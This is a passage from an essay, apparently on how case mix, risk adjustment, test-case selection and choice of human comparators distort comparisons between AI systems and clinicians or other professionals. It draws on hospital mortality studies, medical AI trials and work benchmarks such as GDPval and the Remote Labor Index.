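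Mohammed and colleagues suggest spotting such factors by asking whether the recorded value would change if the patient had gone to another hospital. Age would not, but the number of listed diagnoses might. For AI, we can ask whether the difficulty label would change if the other side had handled the case. The length of the finished code depends on who wrote it, but the wording of the original request does not.

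Even a sound difficulty label can carry different risks for humans and AI. A developer may struggle to make the same small edit in 300 files, which an agent can do at once. A one-line fix that depends on something the team never wrote down may be easy for a long-serving colleague and nearly impossible for the agent. People usually judge difficulty by how long a person would need, and there is no reason an AI's failures should follow the same order. When the risks differ, a risk-adjustment model that gives "hard" the same weight for both is wrong about at least one of them.

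One remedy in hospitals is to adjust for measurements that do not depend on who records them. Mohammed, Rudge and colleagues (2013) tried this in *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours of Emergency Admission*, using age, blood tests and vital signs from 23,248 emergency admissions. Their model sorted patients into 17 groups with death rates from 0.2% to 60%. Its C statistic was 0.853 on patients not used to fit it. However, the researchers had to exclude about 30% of emergency admissions because they lacked a full set of measurements.

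*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) appears to give another example of the constant-risk fallacy, but its evidence is weaker than it seems. The Dutch study followed 240,662 patients at six hospitals for five years. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 1.27 for patients admitted only once and 0.35 for those admitted more than 20 times. Readmission rates also differed twofold between the hospitals, so the researchers concluded that the ratios favour hospitals with many repeat patients.

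A patient who dies during a first stay cannot have a second, so all such deaths fall in the "admitted once" group. That group had 8,836 deaths and the model predicted 6,971, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.27. When the researchers instead counted every patient's first admission, including those of people who later came back, they compared the same 8,836 deaths with 9,783 predicted, a ratio of 0.90. When they grouped admissions by whether they were a patient's first, second, and so on, every ratio was between 0.90 and 0.99. Most of the steep gradient therefore comes from sorting patients by their total number of admissions, which depends on whether they died.

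### Recorded risk that rises after publication

Between 1989 and 1992, as New York began publishing its results, the state's death rate after bypass surgery fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The adjusted rate fell more because patients were recorded as increasingly sick.

Some of the patients probably were sicker. But *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years, and the share with heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients' health doesn't change that fast. Every recorded risk factor raises a hospital's expected deaths and so lowers its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E), which gave staff a reason to look harder for risk factors. That may have made the records more accurate, but it also made the early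 years a poor baseline.

Billing records can also list complications of surgery as earlier illnesses. *Using Medicare claims data to assess provider quality for CABG surgery* examined 13,577 bypass patients in New York and found that this miscoding accounted for part of the apparent accuracy of models based on billing data. When the researchers removed the miscoded complications, the C statistic fell from 0.78 to between 0.71 and 0.73. A hospital that damaged a patient's kidneys during surgery could therefore get credit for treating someone who already had kidney problems.

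Recorded risk can also rise without anyone trying to improve a score. Medicare penalises hospitals for high readmission rates, and adjusted rates fell after Congress created the programme. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (2019) traced part of the fall to new electronic standards that let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. Claims with 11 or more diagnoses suddenly became much more common around January 2011. Accounting for this change reduced the fall in adjusted readmissions by 48% for the conditions and hospitals the programme targeted.

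Looking at observed and expected deaths separately can reveal the problem. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for an English trust whose ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.18 in a year. Observed deaths had stayed steady, but expected deaths had fallen, probably because of less thorough record-keeping at one of the trust's two hospitals.

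AI systems that take patients' histories could start the same process. An AI may ask about every past illness and record them all, whereas a hurried physician notes two. The AI's patients then look sicker, which makes its adjusted results look better. In the Kenyan trial, AI support produced better notes, but treatment failed just as often with the AI as without it. If those notes had also listed more illnesses, an analyst who adjusted for them could still have found a benefit.

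### Two ratios that cannot be compared

Nicholl and colleagues describe two equally good hospitals whose observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios were 1.05 and 1.12 only because their case mixes differed. A bigger difference in case mix can give one of two equally good providers a ratio above 1 and the other a ratio below 1.

Suppose two providers both have bad outcomes in 3% of easy cases and 44% of hard ones, and the reference rates are 6% and 40%.

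| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Observed | Expected | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 900 | 100 | 71 | 94 | 0.76 |
| Provider B | 100 | 900 | 399 | 366 | 1.09 |

Both providers have half the reference rate of bad outcomes on easy cases and 1.1 times the reference rate on hard ones. Each provider's O/E is the average of those two figures, weighted by its expected bad outcomes in each group. Easy cases supply 57% of A's expected bad outcomes and less than 2% of B's, so A has a lower O/E even though both perform equally well on each type of case.

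In *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013) measured how large this effect might be, using records of 7,243 very premature babies at 11 British neonatal units. For each pair of units, they assumed that babies of equal risk were equally likely to die in either, took the death rates from one of the two, and calculated both O/E ratios. If the ratios were comparable, one divided by the other would always be 1. This quotient ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 among the three large units that take the sickest babies and from 0.79 to 1.56 among the eight smaller units, and it reached 1.68 across all pairs.

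The highest figures may overstate the problem because they came from applying the death rates of one small unit, where only 11 babies had died. But the result for the three large units suggests that comparing ratios is fairly safe when providers do similar work.

An AI service and a specialist clinic don't have the same case mix. If an AI company reports 24% fewer bad outcomes than expected and a referral hospital reports 9% more, they could be in the same situation as providers A and B.

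### No overlap

Risk adjustment cannot compare two sides on a kind of case that only one of them handled. In the neonatal study, Evans and colleagues left out two units that did not care for babies at risk of death. They were right to do so, since the data could not show how those units would have done with such babies.

A regression can produce an estimate of how an AI compares with experts even on cases the AI never handled. Suppose an AI handles only cases of severity 1 to 3, while experts handle severity 1 to 6. Both fail on 2%, 4% and 8% of cases at severities 1, 2 and 3, and the experts fail on 14%, 25% and 40% at severities 4, 5 and 6. A standard model with one term for "AI" assumes that the gap in log odds between the AI and the experts is the same at every severity. Because there is no gap at severities 1 to 3, the model implies that the AI would also match the experts at severities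 4 to 6. But the model would fit the data just as well if the AI would fail on 80% of cases at severity 6.

Analysts can measure how much two case mixes overlap before they compare results. Evans and colleagues sorted the babies in each unit into six bands of predicted survival, took the smaller of the two units' shares in each band, and added these up. The score runs from 0, for units with no bands in common, to 1, for units with the same case mix. The invented comparison in which experts had 20% easy cases and the AI 90% would score 0.3. A high score does not guarantee an accurate comparison, however. Five of the neonatal comparisons that scored above 0.9 were still out by more than 20%, because the units' own death rates differed from those of the reference.

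### Different models, different rankings

Shahian and colleagues (2010), in *Variability in the Measurement of Hospital-wide Mortality Rates*, gave identical records from Massachusetts hospitals to four organisations that rate hospitals. Of the 28 hospitals that one method rated as having more deaths than expected, 12 had fewer than expected according to at least one of the others. Patients could have avoided or preferred the same hospital, depending on which rating they read.

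Smaller changes of method also matter. When Nicholl and colleagues compared two forms of direct standardisation across 146 English hospitals, two of the eight worst hospitals by one form were not among the worst 40 by the other. Marshall and Mohammed note that New York's model counted diabetes as a risk factor in 1994, 1996, 1998 and 1999 but not in 1995, 1997 or from 2000 to 2003. A surgeon with many diabetic patients therefore got an adjustment for them in only some years, though the disease was presumably just as dangerous throughout.

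Few researchers check how much their choice of risk-adjustment model affects their results. Only six of the 36 studies that Pitches and colleagues reviewed had tried more than one method. The reviewers also repeat a sardonic suggestion that a hospital could calculate its death rate in several ways and publish the lowest.

An analyst comparing coding agents with developers could reasonably adjust for the type of task, the number of files, the programming language or the project. Adjusting for project accounts for the fact that some projects reject most outside contributions whoever writes them, but it discards every project that received changes from only one side. If two defensible models produce different winners, the data don't establish which side is better.

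### Reference models that go out of date

EuroSCORE, a European model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, was developed on data from patients treated in 1995. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef et al., 2012) tested the logistic version of that model on patients from 2010 and found that it predicted 7.57% would die, when 3.9% did. An average hospital in 2010 would therefore have had a ratio of observed to expected deaths of about 0.52. A hospital with 30% fewer deaths than the model predicted would have had about a third more deaths than an average hospital treating the same patients.

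The English ratios drifted in the same way. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports that the national ratio for English hospitals fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, where 100 is the reference level. In 2011, a hospital with a ratio of 80 therefore appeared 20% better than the reference level, although it was 19% worse than the national ratio. Not all of the fall was due to better care, since hospitals were also recording more diagnoses.

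A risk model fitted to old data can make a new AI system look better than it is. A company could compare its system's 2026 results with the number of deaths that a ten-year-old model predicts, and credit the AI with gains that came from better drugs and anaesthesia. The fair comparison is with what human clinicians achieve now, measured on the same scale. New York refits its model every year, which keeps the average hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths near 1 but also causes the changes in the list of risk factors.

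### Small numbers

The United Kingdom is one of the few countries that publish named surgeons' results, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. A surgeon has far fewer patients than a hospital. A surgeon with a true death rate of 4% has a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of losing no patients in 50 operations. If a colleague with a true rate of 2% also does 50 operations, the worse surgeon will have fewer deaths about 18% of the time, and the two will tie another 21% of the time.

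Small patient numbers are also a problem for whole hospitals. Pitches and colleagues cite research showing that, even for common operations, most hospitals treat too few patients for a doubling of the death rate to be statistically significant.

AI developers can often run a system on thousands of stored cases, so their estimate of its average accuracy may be quite precise. The rates of rare but serious errors are harder to estimate. If a system makes no such error in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A system that makes no dangerous mistake in 300 cases might make one in every 100, and if physicians make one in every 500, the system could make them five times as often.

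Stratifying also leaves fewer cases in each group. In the invented comparison where the AI led overall but trailed on both easy and hard cases, only 100 of the AI's 1,000 cases were hard. Its success rate on those was 50%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the experts' ten-point lead on hard cases just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The natural way to account for unrecorded severity is to split the hard cases into finer grades, but that would leave the AI with even fewer cases in each.

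## How test cases are chosen

Risk adjustment is unnecessary when an AI system and a group of experts judge exactly the same cases. The choice of cases still has a large effect on both scores and can determine which is higher.

### Cases published because they were hard

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic software on the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each presents a real patient's history as a puzzle, then gives the final diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the anaesthetist Joseph Alderman calls them "amongst the most challenging diagnostic puzzles in medicine". A case suits the format if the illness was hard to recognise and the diagnosis was eventually certain.

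Choosing difficult cases lowers doctors' scores, and choosing ones with a certain diagnosis makes the cases tidier than real ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, point out that doctors write journal case reports after the diagnosis is known, so they can keep the findings that matter and drop much of what doesn't. For comparison, Wu and colleagues collected the records of 9,302 emergency patients with chest pain, without filtering them by diagnosis. The most common final diagnosis was "chest pain", at 7.4%, and it took 94 different diagnoses to cover half the patients. Patients who leave hospital with no better explanation than their original symptom don't become journal cases.

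Drawing cases at random does not remove selection bias if the source is already selected. *Comparison of GPT-4 omni and physicians for accurate evaluation* describes a test in Turkey in which 30 doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnosed ten X-ray cases, picked at random from a university's orthopaedic teaching website. The random draw makes the ten cases representative only of that website. GPT-4o answered each case ten times, which measures its consistency but does not add cases.

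### Selecting on one side's failures

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases and each is right on 70% of them. Their errors are independent, so knowing that the doctor missed a case doesn't help predict whether the AI did.

| Cases kept | Number | Doctor right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Only those the doctor missed | 300 | 0 (0%) | 210 (70%) |
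| Only those the AI missed | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0 (0%) |
| Those the doctor missed, plus 100 others at random | 400 | 100 (25%) | 280 (70%) |

The AI and the doctors are equally good and are tested on the same cases, yet either can win by 70 points depending on how the cases are chosen. The last row is more realistic, since a collection of hard cases usually includes some that doctors solved, and the AI still leads by 45 points there.

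Researchers normally test different doctors from the ones who originally missed the cases. If doctors' errors were independent, the new doctors would score their usual 70% and the bias would disappear. But doctors learn from similar textbooks and see similar patients, so they tend to miss the same cases. If a second doctor solves 40% of the cases the first one missed and the AI solves 55%, the AI leads by 15 points on those cases, even if the two are equally accurate over the full 1,000.

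Builders of AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often choose questions that models get wrong, so that scores have room to rise. Peter Brodeur, a Boston physician who tests medical AI, says in a statement quoted in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) that models now score close to 100% on multiple-choice tests, so these no longer measure progress. The best-known example of a harder benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions released in 2025. As a rule, a question was eligible only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, which partly explains their very low initial scores. Newer models make different mistakes, so this selection lowers their scores less. Some of the later rise in scores therefore comes from the weaker selection effect, and the rest from better models.

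### Too many sick people, or no healthy ones

Researchers who test AI on medical images usually enrich the set by including far more diseased patients than a clinic would see. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports a test on brain scans from 110 patients with stroke and 110 without. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised all 110 strokes, a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a test catches) of 100%. It raised 18 false alarms, so its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom a test clears) was 83.6%. Overall it was right on 91.8% of scans.

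Enrichment reduces the number of scans a study needs. If 5% of scans showed a stroke, the researchers would have needed 2,200 scans to find 110 with strokes. But accuracy on an enriched set can be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Among 1,000 patients with a 5% stroke rate, GPT-5 would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag about 155 if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Its stroke reports would be right 24% of the time, compared with 86% in the test. The researchers warn against reading the 86% as an estimate for ordinary patients.

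Enrichment can also change which one scores higher. A hypothetical doctor who catches 80% of strokes and wrongly flags 2% of other patients would be right 89% of the time on the half-and-half set, about 3 points behind GPT-5. At a 5% stroke rate, the doctor would score 97.1% and GPT-5 84.4%. Overall accuracy doesn't settle who is better, because it counts a missed stroke and a false alarm as equally bad. Per 1,000 patients at that rate, the doctor would miss ten strokes and raise 19 false alarms, while GPT-5 would miss none and raise 155. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed stroke.

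Sensitivity and specificity depend on which diseased and which healthy people are in the test set, but changing the share of diseased patients does not in itself affect either measure. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this spectrum effect in 1978. Suppose an AI detects 98% of large strokes and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 94.2% on a set where 90% of the strokes are large, but 79% in a clinic where half are small. Specificity similarly depends on the mix of people without the disease. Some of GPT-5's false alarms were on old damage or imaging artefacts, so its specificity would probably have been higher on young, healthy volunteers and lower on elderly patients with many old lesions.

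A test set with no healthy people, such as the journal cases on which Microsoft's system beat physicians, does not measure false alarms. An AI that diagnosed a serious illness in every patient would not be penalized on such a set.

Even sets of real patients can have this gap. Wu and colleagues included only patients admitted to the hospital, which excludes anyone sent home from the emergency department with heartburn. For their main test, they then picked 400 cases across 19 diagnostic categories. In 35% of these, the patient had a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, compared with about 16% of all 9,302 patients.

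Researchers also tend to drop cases without a clear answer, such as those on which an expert panel disagreed. This can favour the human experts, because the remaining cases are those on which experts tend to think alike. Suppose experts agree on 800 of 1,000 cases, and a typical doctor gets 95% of these right and 60% of the other 200. An AI gets 90% of the agreed cases right and 85% of the disputed ones. Over all 1,000 cases, the AI is slightly ahead, at 89% to 88%. If the researchers drop the 200 disputed cases, the doctor is ahead, at 95% to 90%.

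### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

In April 2026, *Science* published a comparison that drew wide press coverage, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). Five of its experiments tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on curated cases. A sixth tested its successor, o1, on real emergency patients.

| Experiment | Cases | AI | Physicians | AI significantly ahead? |
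|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal puzzles | 143 | Diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time, ranked first 52% | Less accurate on the 101 puzzles that an earlier study gave to physicians | Ahead, but no significance test in the main text |
| Teaching cases: written reasoning | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainee) | Yes |
| Teaching cases: dangerous diagnoses listed | 18 | Median 92% | Somewhat lower or similar | No |
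| Choosing the next steps in care | 5 | Median 89% | Median 34%, or 41% with help from GPT-4 | Yes |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 6 | Median 97% | Median 74%, or 76% with help from GPT-4 | No |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more widely | Clearly better on one case |
| Emergency patients, at triage | 76 | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | Yes |

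o1-preview may have seen many of the journal puzzles in training, so it could have answered some from memory. The researchers checked by comparing its results on puzzles from before and after the end of its training data. It solved 79.8% of the earlier puzzles and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 34 later puzzles, too few to rule out a modest advantage from memory, though a large one is unlikely.

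Several of the other experiments used very few cases. In the five-case experiment on next steps, 46 physicians using conventional resources completed 197 cases between them, and another 46 using GPT-4 completed 178. These data give a good idea of how physicians handle those five cases but little evidence about how they would handle others. On the six unpublished cases, o1-preview scored 20.2 points above physicians with conventional resources, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 points below to 40.9 above, so the result is compatible with a large advantage or none. Goh and colleagues (2024) had already used these six cases in *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*. In that study, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it, a result that Emanuel and colleagues cite.

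Brodeur and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, but noted in the discussion that gains over earlier models were not robust for dangerous diagnoses or for the six unpublished cases. In the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had made the stronger claim of "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment".

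The emergency experiment is the strongest of the six, because its patients were chosen at random and the physicians judged the same ones as the AI. The patients had come to a Boston hospital's emergency department during a two-week period and been admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The researchers gave the text of the medical record to o1, GPT-4o and two senior specialists in internal medicine at three points: triage (when a nurse decides how urgent the case is), the emergency doctor's examination, and admission. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess.

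At triage, o1's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, or something very close, for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. After the emergency doctor's examination, the figures were 55, 47 and 40. By admission, when the most information was available, they were 62, 60 and 53, and the difference was no longer significant. Nine to 13 patients at triage is a real gap, but the study covered only one hospital and two physicians, and it included no patients who were well enough to go home.

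### What critics and authors said about the results

The sharpest criticism of the emergency experiment came from Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, she argues that an emergency doctor doing triage first wants to know whether the patient has something that could kill them. A doctor who can list only five possible causes of a patient's chest pain will include a rare, deadly one ahead of ordinary heartburn, and will score badly if the cause turns out to be heartburn. Panthagani would rather measure how often the AI and the doctors each miss a deadly condition. She also notes that the study included no emergency doctors, and that NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines.

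She is right that the headlines were wrong, and the miss rate would be a better measure for triage. But her two objections weaken each other a little. If specialists in internal medicine don't list the deadliest causes first, as emergency doctors do, that habit can't explain why they lost. All 76 patients were ill enough for admission, so a list weighted towards serious illness should have done better on them than on everyone who walks in. The nearest evidence on missed dangers is the experiment with 18 teaching cases, where o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians.

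Another critic, who publishes as allenlimd, argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking schemes reward long lists. In the experiment on next steps, one question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. On one journal puzzle, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and graders still gave the plan one mark out of two. The critic adds that the AI's lead was biggest where the marking rewarded lists most, and small or absent where it rewarded focused judgement.

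This probably inflated the gap of 89% to 34%. It can't easily explain all of it, because GPT-4 also tends to write long answers and it got 42% under the same scheme. Nor does it apply much to the emergency patients, since nobody could list more than five diagnoses there. (allenlimd mistakenly describes the 67.1% at triage as the share of patients for whom o1 ranked the right diagnosis first. It counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list.)

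In the Science Media Centre reactions, the mathematician Wei Xing noted that the researchers did not analyse where the model fails, so nobody knows whether its errors cluster in groups such as elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms. If they do, the model could score much lower than 67% at a hospital with more of these patients.

The researchers themselves describe the emergency task as a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are mostly about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. They also note that the AI and the physicians saw only text, and that cases clinicians have cleaned up may overstate how well AI would do with messy records. eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* quotes Brodeur's warning that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest "unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to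 harm", which is close to the critic's point about long lists.

Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, defends a narrower claim. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports that he sees the study as showing that the models' diagnostic skill holds up on real clinical data and is not an artefact of written vignettes. He does not think that deploying a model would by itself improve care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* reports that he also doubts the AI would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The experiment supports the narrower claim, at least for newly admitted patients.

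### Newer models

o1-preview and o1 date from 2024, and OpenAI's later o3 model, which the *JAMA* essay cites, did better on the same series of journal puzzles. Other recent tests have used more ordinary patients, and their results are mixed.

The result most favourable to AI comes from primary care. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares Doctorina, a clinical AI system, with physicians on 150 cases. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases, and the physicians' did in 57%. Reviewers graded four general-purpose models separately, and these scored between 66.7% and 78.7%. When the graders also accepted any alternative diagnosis in the reference answer, the physicians' score rose to 85% and Doctorina's to 97.3%, which halved the gap.

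The AI's lead disappeared with real clinic patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE, running on the 2025 model Gemini 2.5, questioned patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', and rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient and had access to AMIE's transcript, though 27% of those who answered a survey had not had time to read it.

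These patients were also a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and the analysis covers 98 patients. They had to speak English as their main language, use the clinic's online portal and own a computer or similar device other than a phone. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and visits for mental health problems, and participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. Unlike a puzzle series, though, the study kept cases whose final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement that no test had confirmed, and these made up 52 of the 98. AMIE's accuracy was, if anything, higher on these cases, though a presumed diagnosis is a weaker standard to check it against.

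Wu and colleagues made the task harder by giving ten downloadable models only a chest pain patient's triage record and history and requiring them to request each examination. The best model was right about half the time. With text alone, the models missed between 24% and 45% of the conditions that can kill quickly. Every model improved when the researchers provided the whole record. When choosing their own tests, most models achieved only two-fifths to four-fifths of that improvement. An evaluation that begins with a complete write-up therefore leaves out a large part of the difficulty.

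Four emergency physicians in China did the same task and scored 2.70 out of 5, while the best model scored 3.41. The physicians missed 33.6% of the deadly conditions, compared with 24.8% for that model. This is weak evidence that the models are better, because the physicians read machine-translated American records and each worked on different patients. One physician missed 25.6% of the deadly conditions and another missed 50%. The researchers discarded physicians' attempts that took under 30 seconds or involved no tests, which presumably raised the human score. Most of the models were small, so the leading commercial systems might do better.

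Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in 21 models tested by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The models were good at reaching a final diagnosis but poor at the open-ended reasoning that comes first. This seems to conflict with o1's large lead at triage, but part of the explanation may be that o1 only had to name possible diagnoses from notes a nurse had already taken.

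### Office work and freelance projects

Two benchmarks of paid work, both published in autumn 2025, show how much the choice of tasks can affect a score. The best AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks in one and 2.5% of the projects in the other.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations. They are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product, and OpenAI released 220 of them. Other professionals compared the AI's products with the human-made ones without being told which was which. Anthropic's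 Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The tasks leave out physical work and work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, specialised company software or talking to other people. Each request includes all the context needed, whereas in a real job finding out what the client wants can be much of the work. The models did worse when the researchers supplied less context. The tasks are also fairly short. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of seven hours of expert time, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks, which typically have a single reference file. It introduces 83 further tasks with a median of four hours and six files.

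The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and game development. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them as finished work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the human's, and the best AI agent of 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects.

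Of Upwork's 64 categories of work, 43 met Mazeika and colleagues' criteria and 23 ended up in the index. They left out projects that need teamwork or contact with the client, which probably raised AI's score. But they also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so they chose categories partly by how well AI performed. If writing had made up a tenth of the index and AI had completed half of those projects, the top score would have been about 7%, nearly three times the actual score. They dropped only whole categories for this reason, not individual projects that a model had solved.

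The human side had a bigger advantage because freelancers sold the researchers work they had already completed successfully, which makes the human success rate 100% by construction. Projects that a freelancer abandoned or a client rejected could not enter the index. An AI score of 60% would therefore not mean that AI was 40 points worse than freelancers, who also fail at some jobs.

Scores on the index have since risen steeply. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The exclusions still affect these scores. If writing projects made up a tenth of the total and had a 90% success rate, Fable 5.2's score would be about 46%. But the exclusions can't explain the rise from 2.5% if the projects and the grading standard have stayed the same.

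## Which experts the AI is compared with

The freelancers whose projects make up the Remote Labor Index had a 100% success rate before any AI attempted those projects. In other tests, the human score also depends on whom the researchers recruited and what they allowed them to do.

A hypothetical hospital has ten specialties, and a set of test cases is spread evenly across them. A specialist solves 90% of the cases in their own field and 40% of the rest, or 45% overall. A generalist solves 55% of all cases. An AI that solves 75% therefore outscores every individual doctor. But hospitals send patients to particular doctors. If this hospital sends 80% of its cases to the right specialist and the other 20% to a wrong one, its doctors together solve 80%, more than the AI. Both results are correct, and a company could publish either as a comparison with doctors.

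Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians working under two sets of rules, and the results show how much those rules matter.

### How Microsoft tested its system

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. The journal picks such cases partly because they are hard. A physician or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and cloudy patches on his lung scans. They can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis.

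A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test not mentioned in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the file. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, so players could tell they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

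Another model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The Judge and the best version of MAI-DxO both ran on OpenAI's o3, which could have made the marking lenient. To check, Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 56 diagnoses from each side. They disagreed with five of the Judge's 112 marks and thought four of those were too strict.

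MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for an existing model. The model plays five doctors in turn: one ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. The most accurate version runs several of these panels in parallel and uses another panel to choose among their answers.

The human comparison group consisted of 21 physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone, in a text chat with the same Gatekeeper. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, which Microsoft had kept hidden from its developers, and completed an average of 36 each.

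The physicians were right 19.9% of the time. MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time in a low-cost configuration and 85.5% in the most accurate one. The AI's figures cover all 304 cases, but this doesn't inflate them, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases the physicians worked on. In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented the result as an accuracy more than four times that of experienced physicians. The physicians were experienced, but mostly in primary care, where doctors would normally refer such patients to someone else.

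The average also leaves out the differences between doctors. The best of the 21 scored 41%, about twice the average, though some of that was probably luck. If all 21 had a true rate of 20%, the highest score among them over 36 cases each would still have been about 33%. Comparing an AI with the best human in a small group therefore slightly favours the humans, because the top score partly reflects who got the most suitable cases. This did not change the ranking here, since GPT-4o, a much weaker model than o3, scored 49.3% even without the five-doctor instructions.

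### Physicians who could not look anything up

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical information. The original cases are on the internet, so a search might have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' ability without AI help.

These are good reasons to keep physicians off the journal's website, but much weaker reasons to deny them a reference book on rare infections. The ban was also harder on the physicians than on the AI, even though it applied to both. A language model is trained on a great deal of medical text, so it loses less by working without references than a physician who is used to looking things up.

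Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians were tested without textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues or feedback, which they consider core resources of modern medicine. They also argued that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. This second objection is weaker than it sounds. If individual physicians' scores typically differed from the average by 10 points, the average of 21 would be uncertain by only about 4 points either way, which is small next to a 60-point gap. Testing more generalists would have made their average score more precise, but it would not have shown how haematologists would score.

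Nori and colleagues concede most of this. They call the physicians' result a "first-order approximation" and note that real generalists might refer the harder cases and can consult colleagues, textbooks, treatment guidelines or even a language model.

### What changed in the 2026 version

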